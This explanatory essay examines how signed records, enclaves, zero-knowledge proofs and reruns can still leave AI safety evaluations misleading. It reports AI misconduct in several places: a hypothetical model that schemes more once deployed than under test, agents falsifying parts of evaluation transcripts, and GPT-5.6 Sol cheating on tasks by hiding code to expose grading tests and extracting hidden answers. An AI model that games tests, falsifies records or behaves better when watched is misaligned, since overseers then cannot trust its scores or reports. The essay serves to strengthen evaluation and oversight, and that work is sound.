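# Why authenticated AI evaluation evidence can still mislead oversight

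## What must be true before a test result tells an overseer that a model is safe?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to do it. Testers might send the model several hundred requests for help with fraud and count how often it complies, or put it on a practice network and see whether it can break into the machines there. Developers publish such results when they release a model, and regulators have begun to act on them, so both have reason to want records that outsiders can trust. Cryptography supplies part of that trust. With a digital signature, or a chip that certifies which software it loaded, a developer can produce authenticated evidence, which is a record that lets a regulator check where it came from and whether it has been changed, without taking the developer's word. How much the record implies about safety still depends on how the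 test worked, who ran it and what they left out.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation tests one version of a model. Developers keep changing their models between major releases, so a regulator can learn little about the May version from a result for the March version unless somebody tracks what changed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists this as one of four ways a safety argument based only on test scores can fail. The same version can also perform differently from one supplier to another, because companies that serve a model may compress it or limit how much text it can take in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns of this in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators.

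The testers then give the model tasks. Some make their own. OpenAI, for example, draws difficult requests from real user traffic and from people it asks to provoke bad behaviour. Others use a benchmark, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of test data and a way of measuring performance on it, typically adopted by a research community to compare models. The model may run within a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and steps to follow. An evaluation run is one execution of the test, with one model and one group of settings. It produces transcripts of what the model received, wrote and did.

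A scorer, which can be a program, another model or a person, turns the transcripts into a score using rules that someone chose. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, sometimes refuses dangerous tasks in tests of its abilities, leaving the testers unsure whether it could have done them. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counts such refusals as successes. This rule guards against underrating the model's abilities but sometimes overrates them. Another laboratory could count the refusals as failures and get a lower score from identical transcripts.

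A test score matters to an overseer once somebody sets a threshold, the point at which a risk calls for action. Some thresholds are counts, but others are written descriptions that testers have to translate into scores. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. No benchmark score is equivalent to that description. Deciding whether to release the model, delay it, strengthen its safeguards or restrict access also takes judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework for letting an internal advisory group decide whether safeguards are good enough, which opens the decision to discretion.

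So a failure rate never depends on the model alone. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) writes that it also depends on the procedure for provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat the testers had in mind and how they sampled. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

### Who produces the evidence and who relies on it

Developers produce much of the evidence and publish it in system cards, the reports that accompany a model and describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers subjects including harmful requests, attempts to trick the model out of refusing, health advice, deception and dangerous capabilities. It also has sections on outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by the evaluator Apollo Research. Developers cite the same kind of evidence in launch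 announcements. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported that, in a new test it had designed itself, an earlier model without its production safeguards had gone beyond an authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never had.

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A few, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested models before release. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

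In the European Union this evidence can now lead to penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any part that outside evaluators played, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Insurers and investors also have an interest in the results. The US standards agency NIST asked procurement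 specialists and business decision-makers, as users of evaluation reports, to comment on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

These readers often lack the context they need. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on how fully they supplied this context. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers had evaluated, 0.35 on the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 on how the testers were selected and paid. These scores measure reporting, so the tests behind a low-scoring report may still have been good.

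### Five failures in 200

A fictional case illustrates the gap between a test record and the conclusion that a model is safe. A developer wants to release a model. The regulator allows at most 5 failures on 200 harmful requests, where a failure means giving the requested help. The developer submits a signed record containing the model's fingerprint, all 200 transcripts, the mark for each and the total number of failures. The signature is valid. The total is 5, or 2.5 percent, so one more failure would have stopped the release.

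Before the regulator can get from this record to "safe to release", six things have to be true:

1. Nobody has altered the record.
2. The record describes what happened: this model received these requests and gave these answers, and the scorer marked them correctly.
3. The run is representative of all the runs the developer made.
4. The test measures the danger that worries the regulator.
5. The testers made enough effort to bring out the model's dangerous behaviour.
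6. The conclusion follows from the result.

If an employee changes a 9 to a 5 after signing, the signature no longer matches and the regulator finds out. But a signature doesn't reveal errors made before signing. Suppose the scoring program marks any answer that starts with an apology as a refusal, and in nine cases the model apologises and then helps anyway. The unaltered record shows that the model helped in 5 cases, when the true count is 14. This is one reason *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls for independent checks on the testing apparatus. It also raises a worse possibility, that the model under test has subverted the evaluation.

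Now suppose the scorer is correct, but the developer ran the test six times, got 8, 5, 11, 7, 9 and 10 failures, and submitted only the second run. Every figure in the record is accurate, yet the regulator would have blocked the model on any of the other five results. The developer need not have intended to mislead anyone. Evaluators normally make trial runs to find bugs, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to label their logs as debugging, development or final runs. An engineer may sincerely have labelled the other five as debugging runs.

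Suppose instead that the developer shows every run, and all of them come out near 5. The 200 requests are in English, each is a single message, and the model answers without tools. The regulator fears that criminals will run the model as an agent, with a browser and a memory, over many steps. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, is missing here. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), following the psychometrician Samuel Messick, explains that validity strictly belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, not to the test itself. The same 200 requests could therefore be fair evidence about a chatbot but poor evidence about an agent. In a medical parallel, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that good results from an AI system that reads photographs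 of the retina support relying on it to detect one eye disease, diabetic retinopathy, and that regulators should permit reliance within that scope.

Messick named two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as the English-only requests do, or its scores can depend on something it isn't meant to measure. The model might refuse these 200 requests because it saw them in training. The scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore includes whether researchers have tested explanations such as memorisation and ruled them out. The answer format can also affect scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. On 200 items, a 5-point difference is 10 answers,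 twice the number of failures the rule allows.

Even a test of the right activity can mislead the regulator if the testers don't try hard enough. These testers sent each request once, in plain words. A determined criminal will rephrase a request after a refusal, split it into harmless-looking pieces and try again fifty times. Evaluators call bringing out the most a model can do "elicitation", and too little of it makes a model look less capable than it is. If ten attempts at each request would turn 5 failures into 30, both counts would be correct, because the regulator's rule never specified how many attempts to make.

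Even if all of that is in order, the result is still a sample. The standard exact calculation, at 95 percent confidence, puts the model's underlying failure rate on such requests between 0.8 and 5.7 percent, so the true rate could be more than double the 2.5 percent in the record. A count also treats all failures alike, though five recipes for a nerve agent are far more dangerous than five phishing emails. And 200 requests are too few to test for rare disasters, whatever the score. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would answer all 200 without failing 82 percent of the time. Kaur calculates that testers need 2,995 requests to push that chance below 5 percent, and 29,956 for a model that fails once in 10,000. For a model that fails once in 100, 299 requests are enough.

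The inference from a test result to safety can also fail because of what the testers count. In a real example from Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but they counted prompts. A reader therefore cannot work out how often a response was harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

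The test result must also reflect how the model behaves in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues its own aims, in 5 percent of test cases, against a limit of 10 percent. If the model behaves better under test, and its rate in use is 20 percentage points higher, then it schemes in 25 percent of cases once deployed and exceeds the limit despite its passing score.

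### False evidence and misleading evidence

A developer that invents transcripts or edits the total has fabricated evidence. The developer whose scorer mistook apologies for refusals made an honest error, but its record is still false. In the other versions of the story, the run took place, the transcripts are complete and the marks are correct, yet a regulator who concludes that the model is safe may still be wrong.

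Genuine evidence can mislead a regulator without anyone intending it. The team may have only an English-language test, or the testers may have had only four days. Staufer and colleagues warn that developers have a stake in favourable results, and that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead when developers report them selectively or obscurely. But a regulator can be misled even without such a stake. Many of the choices involved also look purely technical. Martino Lena argues that dozens of judgement calls shape a model's safety profile, and that a company can disclose one, as OpenAI did with its refusals, without identifying it as a judgement. If outsiders can't tell that a judgement was made, they have little to contest.

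California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, it exempts statements that developers made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption is sensible for deciding whom to punish, but it helps less in deciding what to believe, because a record that omits five test runs is equally poor evidence whether the developer who left them out was sincere or cynical.

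Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Even at the highest level, an auditor would still have to ask whether the company had picked a suitable test, so the proposal lets auditors set their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the company's.

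## What do a signature and a hardware attestation prove about an evaluation?

Cryptographic tools can help check the first two of the six conditions in the fictional case, that nobody has altered the record and that it describes what happened. Hashes and signatures protect a record once it exists. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs also cover the run that produced it, but require more resources.

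### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, it is infeasible to construct two files that share a string. If the developer in the fictional case publishes the hash of its model, the regulator can later check whether a given file is that model. Publishing the hash before the test commits the developer to that file, because the regulator could detect a swap.

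A hash doesn't show who produced it, so the developer uses a digital signature, which involves two linked keys. The developer keeps one key secret and publishes the other. Signing software combines the secret key with a file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature means that somebody holding the secret key approved the file's exact bytes.

One example of what developers sign is the file that Akka's commercial testing software creates after every red-team run, in which testers attack a model to provoke failures. According to the company's documentation, *Signed evidence*, the file records the experiment, the version of the test data, the software build and model name under test, the styles of attack, the outcome of every attempt, the version of every scoring rule and rubric, and the hash of the final report. An auditor could use it to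 discover, for example, that the developer scored the run with an outdated rubric.

The signing key for this file belongs to the developer's own build process, and the same key would produce an equally valid signature on the results of a run that never took place. Akka therefore goes too far when it writes that a compliance review reads the file as "proof the run happened". The file also identifies the model by name, which can stay the same while the weights change.

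The software described in insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* lets a reader require that the signature come from a particular source, such as GitHub's automated build service. Results that an employee edited and signed on a laptop would then fail the check. But the company still writes the instructions that the build service follows.

A signature also doesn't stop the developer from changing its own record. If it changes 9 failures to 5 and signs again, the new record is as valid as the old one. A public append-only log makes this harder. The log's operator hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the entire log. The operator then signs and publishes that final hash. When the log grows, anyone who kept an old final hash can use a short calculation to check that the new version still contains everything in the old one,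 and so catch an operator who deletes or edits an entry. Once the record with 9 failures is in such a log, the developer can't swap in the version with 5 without the change being detectable.

A log or timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain date. According to the documentation of Falsify, a small tool for timestamping test plans, a receipt shows that the plan existed by the time of the stamp, but not that the run came afterwards. A developer could therefore run the test, look at the results, write a plan to suit them and then stamp it. A log also contains only what somebody has submitted, so if the developer in the fictional case logs one of its six runs, the log will show only that run.

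### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Even with a signature, the regulator must trust the developer to describe the run honestly. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, replaces much of that trust with trust in a chip. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the hardware seals off or encrypts a region of memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. It also hashes each component in turn as the software starts, from the firmware to the operating system, and combines the hashes into a running value called a measurement, so changing any component changes the measurement.

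The chip also holds its own secret key, which it uses to sign the measurement. Certificates tie that key to a genuine chip and, according to the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, lead back to the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. In remote attestation, the machine sends the signed measurement to someone elsewhere, who compares it with the expected value. Whoever requests the report normally supplies a random number for it to include, so that the machine can't answer with an old report.

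The measurement covers only the software. To certify a result, the report has to cover the input and output too. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set this out in notation. A public program f takes a public input x and, if needed, a secret input s, such as a private model, and returns r = f(x, s). The report contains the measurement m of the program and a value d = Hash(x, r), and the chip's key signs both. The verifier then makes three checks:

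- The signature traces back to the chip maker or cloud provider.
- The measurement m matches the one that the verifier works out from the program's published source code.
- The value d matches the hash of the x and r that the verifier received.

If all three checks pass, program f ran in a genuine enclave and gave output r for input x. This conclusion depends on somebody having read f, because f calculates d. A dishonest program could put the hash of an invented answer in d, and the chip would sign it. The verifier must also be able to build the identical program from its source code, which Gloria Z notes is still not the norm.

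Jin and colleagues used this scheme to show that an AI agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, which is software that screens what goes into and comes out of an agent. When they tampered with their own system, verification caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the signed report and all 100 to the agent's answers. Guardrail checks and answers took 25 to 38 percent longer inside an enclave than outside one, and verifying a report took about 5 milliseconds.

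In these experiments, the agent's model and the content-safety model both ran on outside services, which the program in the enclave called over the internet. The attestation covered the calls but not the machines that answered them. An evaluation could have the same gap. If attested testing software sends its questions to a developer's ordinary online service, the regulator knows which questions the software sent and how it scored the answers, but not which model produced them.

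### Attestable Audits

Closing this gap means putting the model inside the enclave as well. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for doing so when the developer won't share its weights, the auditor won't show the developer its test questions, and a third party owns the computer. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and the test data.
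2. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. It issues an attestation that covers the public key, which the developer and the auditor both check.
3. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the code and data, in such a way that only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, which prevents malicious code on either side from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The audit code produces a single aggregate result.
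5. The enclave publishes the result in a public log, together with an attestation that ties it to the hash of the model and the hash of the audit code and data. It then shuts down.

The attestation supports only the claim that an enclave running the specified published software applied a particular audit to a particular model, each identified by its hash, and obtained the stated result. The paper's pseudocode omits the result from the data the chip signs, evidently by mistake, since the text includes it. Implementations need to include it, because otherwise a cheat could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

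Because only the aggregate result leaves the enclave, the developer never sees the questions and can't train its next model on them. But outsiders can't read the transcripts either. If the agreed audit code contained the scorer that counts apologies as refusals, the enclave would run it as written and the chip would sign the incorrect total.

Customers also need to know whether the model they are using is the one that passed the audit. Schnabl and colleagues use a second enclave to check this, which downloads the audit's attestation from the log. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the audited model's. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets an answer with a new attestation linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a clean audit can take that attestation to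 the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in an Amazon enclave. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4 percent, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI models. The results were much closer on a test of toxic language, where the compressed model produced toxic output in 2.4 percent of cases and the uncompressed model in 2.6 percent.

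The enclave was also slow. It generated 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but their price table gives $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the $2.61 listed for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Running without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold with GPUs that support enclaves. Nvidia's H100 already supports them, but Gloria Z points out that frontier models are too large to fit in a single enclave, so the protection has to extend across many chips.

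Attestable Audits is a fixed procedure for one kind of audit. According to *Cove* (2026), researchers have been building a custom protocol for each scheme and re-establishing the chain of trust whenever the parties or their private materials change. *Cove* offers reusable attested steps that an auditor can combine into longer workflows among several parties who distrust one another. The paper describes three applications: confidential benchmarks like the one above, answers that come with attested evidence about the model's capabilities, and a procedure for two parties to verify each other's capabilities. The open-source version runs on Intel's enclave technology, and the demonstration covers the confidential benchmark.

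### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trust in a chip. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a way to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. In what the survey calls verifiable testing, the statement is that a reported score follows from running a committed model on a declared test set under a specified procedure. The regulator in the fictional case could confirm, without receiving the weights, that the committed model produces 5 failures on the 200 requests. The proof would also have to include the scoring, which is possible when the scorer is a program or another model but not when it is a person.

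*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main components of such proofs. The developer first commits to the weights, using a fingerprint that lets it later reveal chosen values and show that they belong to the committed weights. It must then prove the arithmetic, most of which is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the product is a long sum.

Suppose the developer claims that a sum of 4,096 terms equals v. In the sumcheck protocol, the developer sends the regulator a short polynomial p, where p(0) should equal the sum of one half of the terms and p(1) the sum of the other half. The regulator checks that p(0) + p(1) = v, picks a random number r, and asks for a proof that a new sum, half as long, equals p(r). If the developer's total is false, it has to send a false polynomial to pass this check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more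 than d points, so if the regulator picks r from a very large range, the developer will almost certainly have another false sum to prove. Since 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12, one value remains after 12 rounds, and the regulator checks it against the commitments. In practice, a hash function supplies the random numbers, so the developer can send the whole proof as one file.

Some steps are hard to express as sums, such as the functions a model applies between matrix multiplications. For these, the developer uses a table of valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used appears in the table. Much of the computation needed for the proof comes from accounting for every intermediate value in exact arithmetic, whereas AI chips get their speed from approximate arithmetic with short numbers.

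Even so, the technique has advanced quickly. One of the earlier systems that Xia and colleagues review took almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100 GPU, it processes about 111 tokens per second when handling 24 texts at once. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the same text in normal service.

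FlashProve's speed of 111 tokens per second counts all the text that a proof processes, but by default each proof covers a text of 1,024 tokens and certifies only the one token that follows. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that such a proof takes 58.8 seconds for a single text and about 21 more to verify. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. If that took no longer than the default, proving 200 exchanges of 1,024 tokens each would take about half an hour on one GPU. A regulator could reasonably demand that, but an agent that works for hours produces transcripts far longer than 1,024 tokens.

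Solberg's own system, Sable, handles up to 16,384 tokens and proves entire replies, including the model's random choices of words. For models of around 32 billion parameters, proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves work by proving only part of the computation. Its test on a model with 70 billion parameters sealed 163 parts, proved five of them in 1,259 seconds, and limited the text to eight tokens.

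All the models in these demonstrations have openly available weights. Model size is no longer the main obstacle to routine use in frontier evaluations, since 400 billion parameters was considered very large until recently. The remaining obstacles are the length of the text, the cost, and the fact that both FlashProve and Sable prove a stand-in for the model, which differs slightly because it uses whole-number arithmetic instead of the usual approximate arithmetic. Solberg found that the stand-in for one 32-billion-parameter model preferred a different next token from the original at 13.7 percent of positions. For FlashProve, the disagreement was 6.8 percent on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another.

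Song's alternative uses spot checks to verify the computation the provider actually ran. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every response, and still pass. These checks may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but they are too loose for a safety test, because changing a few words is enough to turn a helpful answer into a refusal.

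### What the tools catch

The tools differ most in how well they work against a dishonest developer. The attestation entries below are for a model that runs inside the enclave.

| What goes wrong | Developer's signature | Signature in a public log | Attested run | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits the score | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The developer edits the score and signs again | Missed | Caught if the original is in the log | Caught | Caught |
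| The developer tests a different model under the same name | Missed | Missed | Caught if the regulator has the right model's hash | Caught if the regulator has the right model's commitment |
| The developer invents the model's answers | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The agreed scorer mistakes help for refusal | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Catching a swapped model is valuable because providers have a motive to swap. Xia and colleagues note that a company may serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises, and that customers would find this hard to detect. The tools also catch honest mistakes. Schnabl and colleagues give the examples of a company mixing up two audit results or deploying the wrong version.

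Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs also remove a common reason for refusing an audit. Developers can reasonably object to handing over weights worth billions of dollars, and auditors to handing over questions that would be useless once the developer had trained on them. An enclave lets the audit run without either side handing these over. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that this could encourage more developers to volunteer for testing before release and shift the cost of audits from regulators to the companies.

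### Where the guarantees end

Every attestation depends on trusting the chip's maker and on the physical security of the machine, which the developer under test may own. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also increases the risk of leaking the model or the questions, because an attacker needs to break only one enclave to get them.

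A second limit is that an attestation covers only what the hardware measures. Gloria Z considers gaps in this coverage perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail, and the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design. Settings that the software reads at start-up can change its behaviour without changing the measurement. In an evaluation, these might include the instructions given to the model, the number of attempts it gets or the maximum length of its answers. If they are in a file the hardware doesn't measure, the developer can alter the test while the attestation stays valid. An attestation also covers only one enclave, and the same machine could be running another with a different model and no monitoring.

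The model that auditors test may also differ from the one that people use. Attestable Audits lets a developer audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model. An additional attestation shows that the copy came from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues write that this allows the developer to convince others that the audit is "a valid approximation". But the attestation doesn't show how closely the copy behaves like the original. In the prototype, the two versions were almost equal on toxic language, but the copy scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, which nobody could have learned from the hashes. If a test of dangerous knowledge showed the same pattern, the audited copy would look less capable than the model the public receives. The whole-number stand-ins used in zero-knowledge proofs may also behave differently from the deployed model, so a developer that relies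 on a stand-in should publish how far its results differ from the deployed model's on the safety test itself.

None of these tools can correct a record that was false before anyone signed it. The independent evaluator METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Attestation helps if the software that records the run is out of reach of the model being tested, and confirming that requires someone to inspect the design. A measurement taken at start-up doesn't guarantee that nothing changes once the model is running.

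Proof that a safeguard ran can help a developer deceive people about safety, as Jin and colleagues warn about their own system. In their tests, one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. The proof would be equally valid whether the guardrail judged the content correctly or not. Users can check the proof only if the guardrail's code is public, which also lets a malicious developer study the code and find ways around the guardrail. The developer of a financial news agent, for example, could bypass the guardrail, give users false advice and show them a valid proof that it had run. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community regards as best practice, and they expect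 most casual users to rely on the community to identify them.

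## Does getting the same number on a rerun confirm the result?

A regulator who doubts the fictional developer's count of 5 failures in 200 could run the test again. A second count near 5 would make it much less likely that the developer invented the first. But a rerun shows whether a procedure gives a stable number, and even a badly designed procedure can give a very stable one. If the scorer wrongly counts apologies as refusals, for example, it will do so again on the second run.

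### What has to stay the same

To repeat a run, the second team has to match the first on six things:

- The model version, preferably identified by a hash of the weights, because names are unreliable. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) notes that another of its reports calls the same snapshot "Model 3 Early".
- The prompts, including hidden instructions and any text that the software inserts along the way.
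- The sampling settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, because a single score would hide the difference.
- The scaffold, which decides what the model sees at each step and when the attempt ends.
- The tool environment, meaning the practice machine and its software. Updating one package can make a task impossible.
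- The scorer. If it is a model, its version and prompts matter too.

An outsider testing a hosted model controls only some of the things that can affect its score. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, argues that a seller can set the quality of a hosted model with a control the buyer can't see, and that this can happen without a fault or bad intent. If the score changes on a rerun, the outsider may be unable to tell whether the model changed, the company served it differently, or the difference was due to chance.

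### Why identical settings can give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Testers can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. Even with this setting, a model running on large servers often gives different answers to the same prompt.

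Reruns can differ because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem. A server handles requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chip adds up its long sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and every later token depends on that choice. An agent that types one different command early may spend the next hour on a different approach.

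Engineers can make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this usually slows the model, and customers of a hosted model generally can't require it. A regulator should therefore expect a rerun to produce similar totals but different transcripts. If the model samples at random, the totals will vary too. For example, if each of the 200 requests independently had a 2.5 percent chance of producing a failure, two honest runs would differ by four or more failures about a quarter of the time.

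### When the model is gone

Once a provider withdraws a hosted model, outsiders can't rerun evaluations on it. They could use a published hash to identify a preserved copy of the weights, but not to recover deleted weights. If only the transcripts survive, a new team can mark them again but can't ask the model new questions.

Results can stop being comparable even while the model is still available. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI takes the scores for older models from the latest versions of those models. It warns that earlier published scores are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast how often that model would produce disallowed content in use. It then changed its forecasting pipeline so much that, by the time of the GPT-5.6 card, it considered a fair check of the forecast against actual results infeasible.

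### Rerunning, rescoring and testing afresh

A rerun of the fictional test would again give a total near 5. If the regulator instead marked the original transcripts with a corrected scorer, the total would be 14. Rescoring takes little effort, and it works even after the developer has withdrawn the model. But it can't show that the 200 English requests were a poor test of an agent with a browser. To find that out, somebody has to test the claim again with different tasks and preferably a different method.

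Rescoring sometimes changes very little. In the changelog of its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic (2026) lowered a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, from 53.1 to 53.0 percent after an improved detector found three more instances of cheating. But a new scoring rule can also change a ranking substantially. Of the eight models OpenAI compares on HealthBench, a test of health advice, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score but the lowest score after OpenAI adjusts for answer length.

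OpenAI also used two different tests to check for disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. On a benchmark of difficult prompts, the GPT-5.6 models produced disallowed content about as often as their predecessors, except for gore. OpenAI then took real conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had Sol write the final reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. This method also predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but it showed a different problem, a rise in sexual content from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. The agreement on the overall level is better evidence than a rerun of either test would have been, but it isn't fully independent because OpenAI ran both tests and wrote the policies that defined a violation.

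### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different results from one set of runs. METR was estimating the model's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not how long the model works. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

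To get the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ H − log₂ t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is one half. H is the horizon, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. When β is small, the curve is nearly flat, so a slight change in the data can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50 percent.

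For example, suppose a model succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at one-hour tasks. In 10 attempts at eight-hour tasks, it cheats three times, and in the other seven it succeeds five times and fails twice.

| How the tester treats the three cheating attempts | Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 5 of 10 | 8 hours |
| Leaves them out | 5 of 7 | about 35 hours |
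| As successes | 8 of 10 | about 280 hours |

In the last row, the log-odds fall from 2.20 at one hour to 1.39 at eight hours, or 0.27 per doubling of task length. At that rate, they would reach zero after another 5.13 doublings, which puts the horizon at about 280 hours, even though nobody gave the model a task longer than eight hours.

METR's real task suite has a similar weakness. When a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on the few long ones. The tasks behind the original time horizon mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). For Sol, METR used Time Horizon 1.1, which applies the same method to a larger suite (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

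Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

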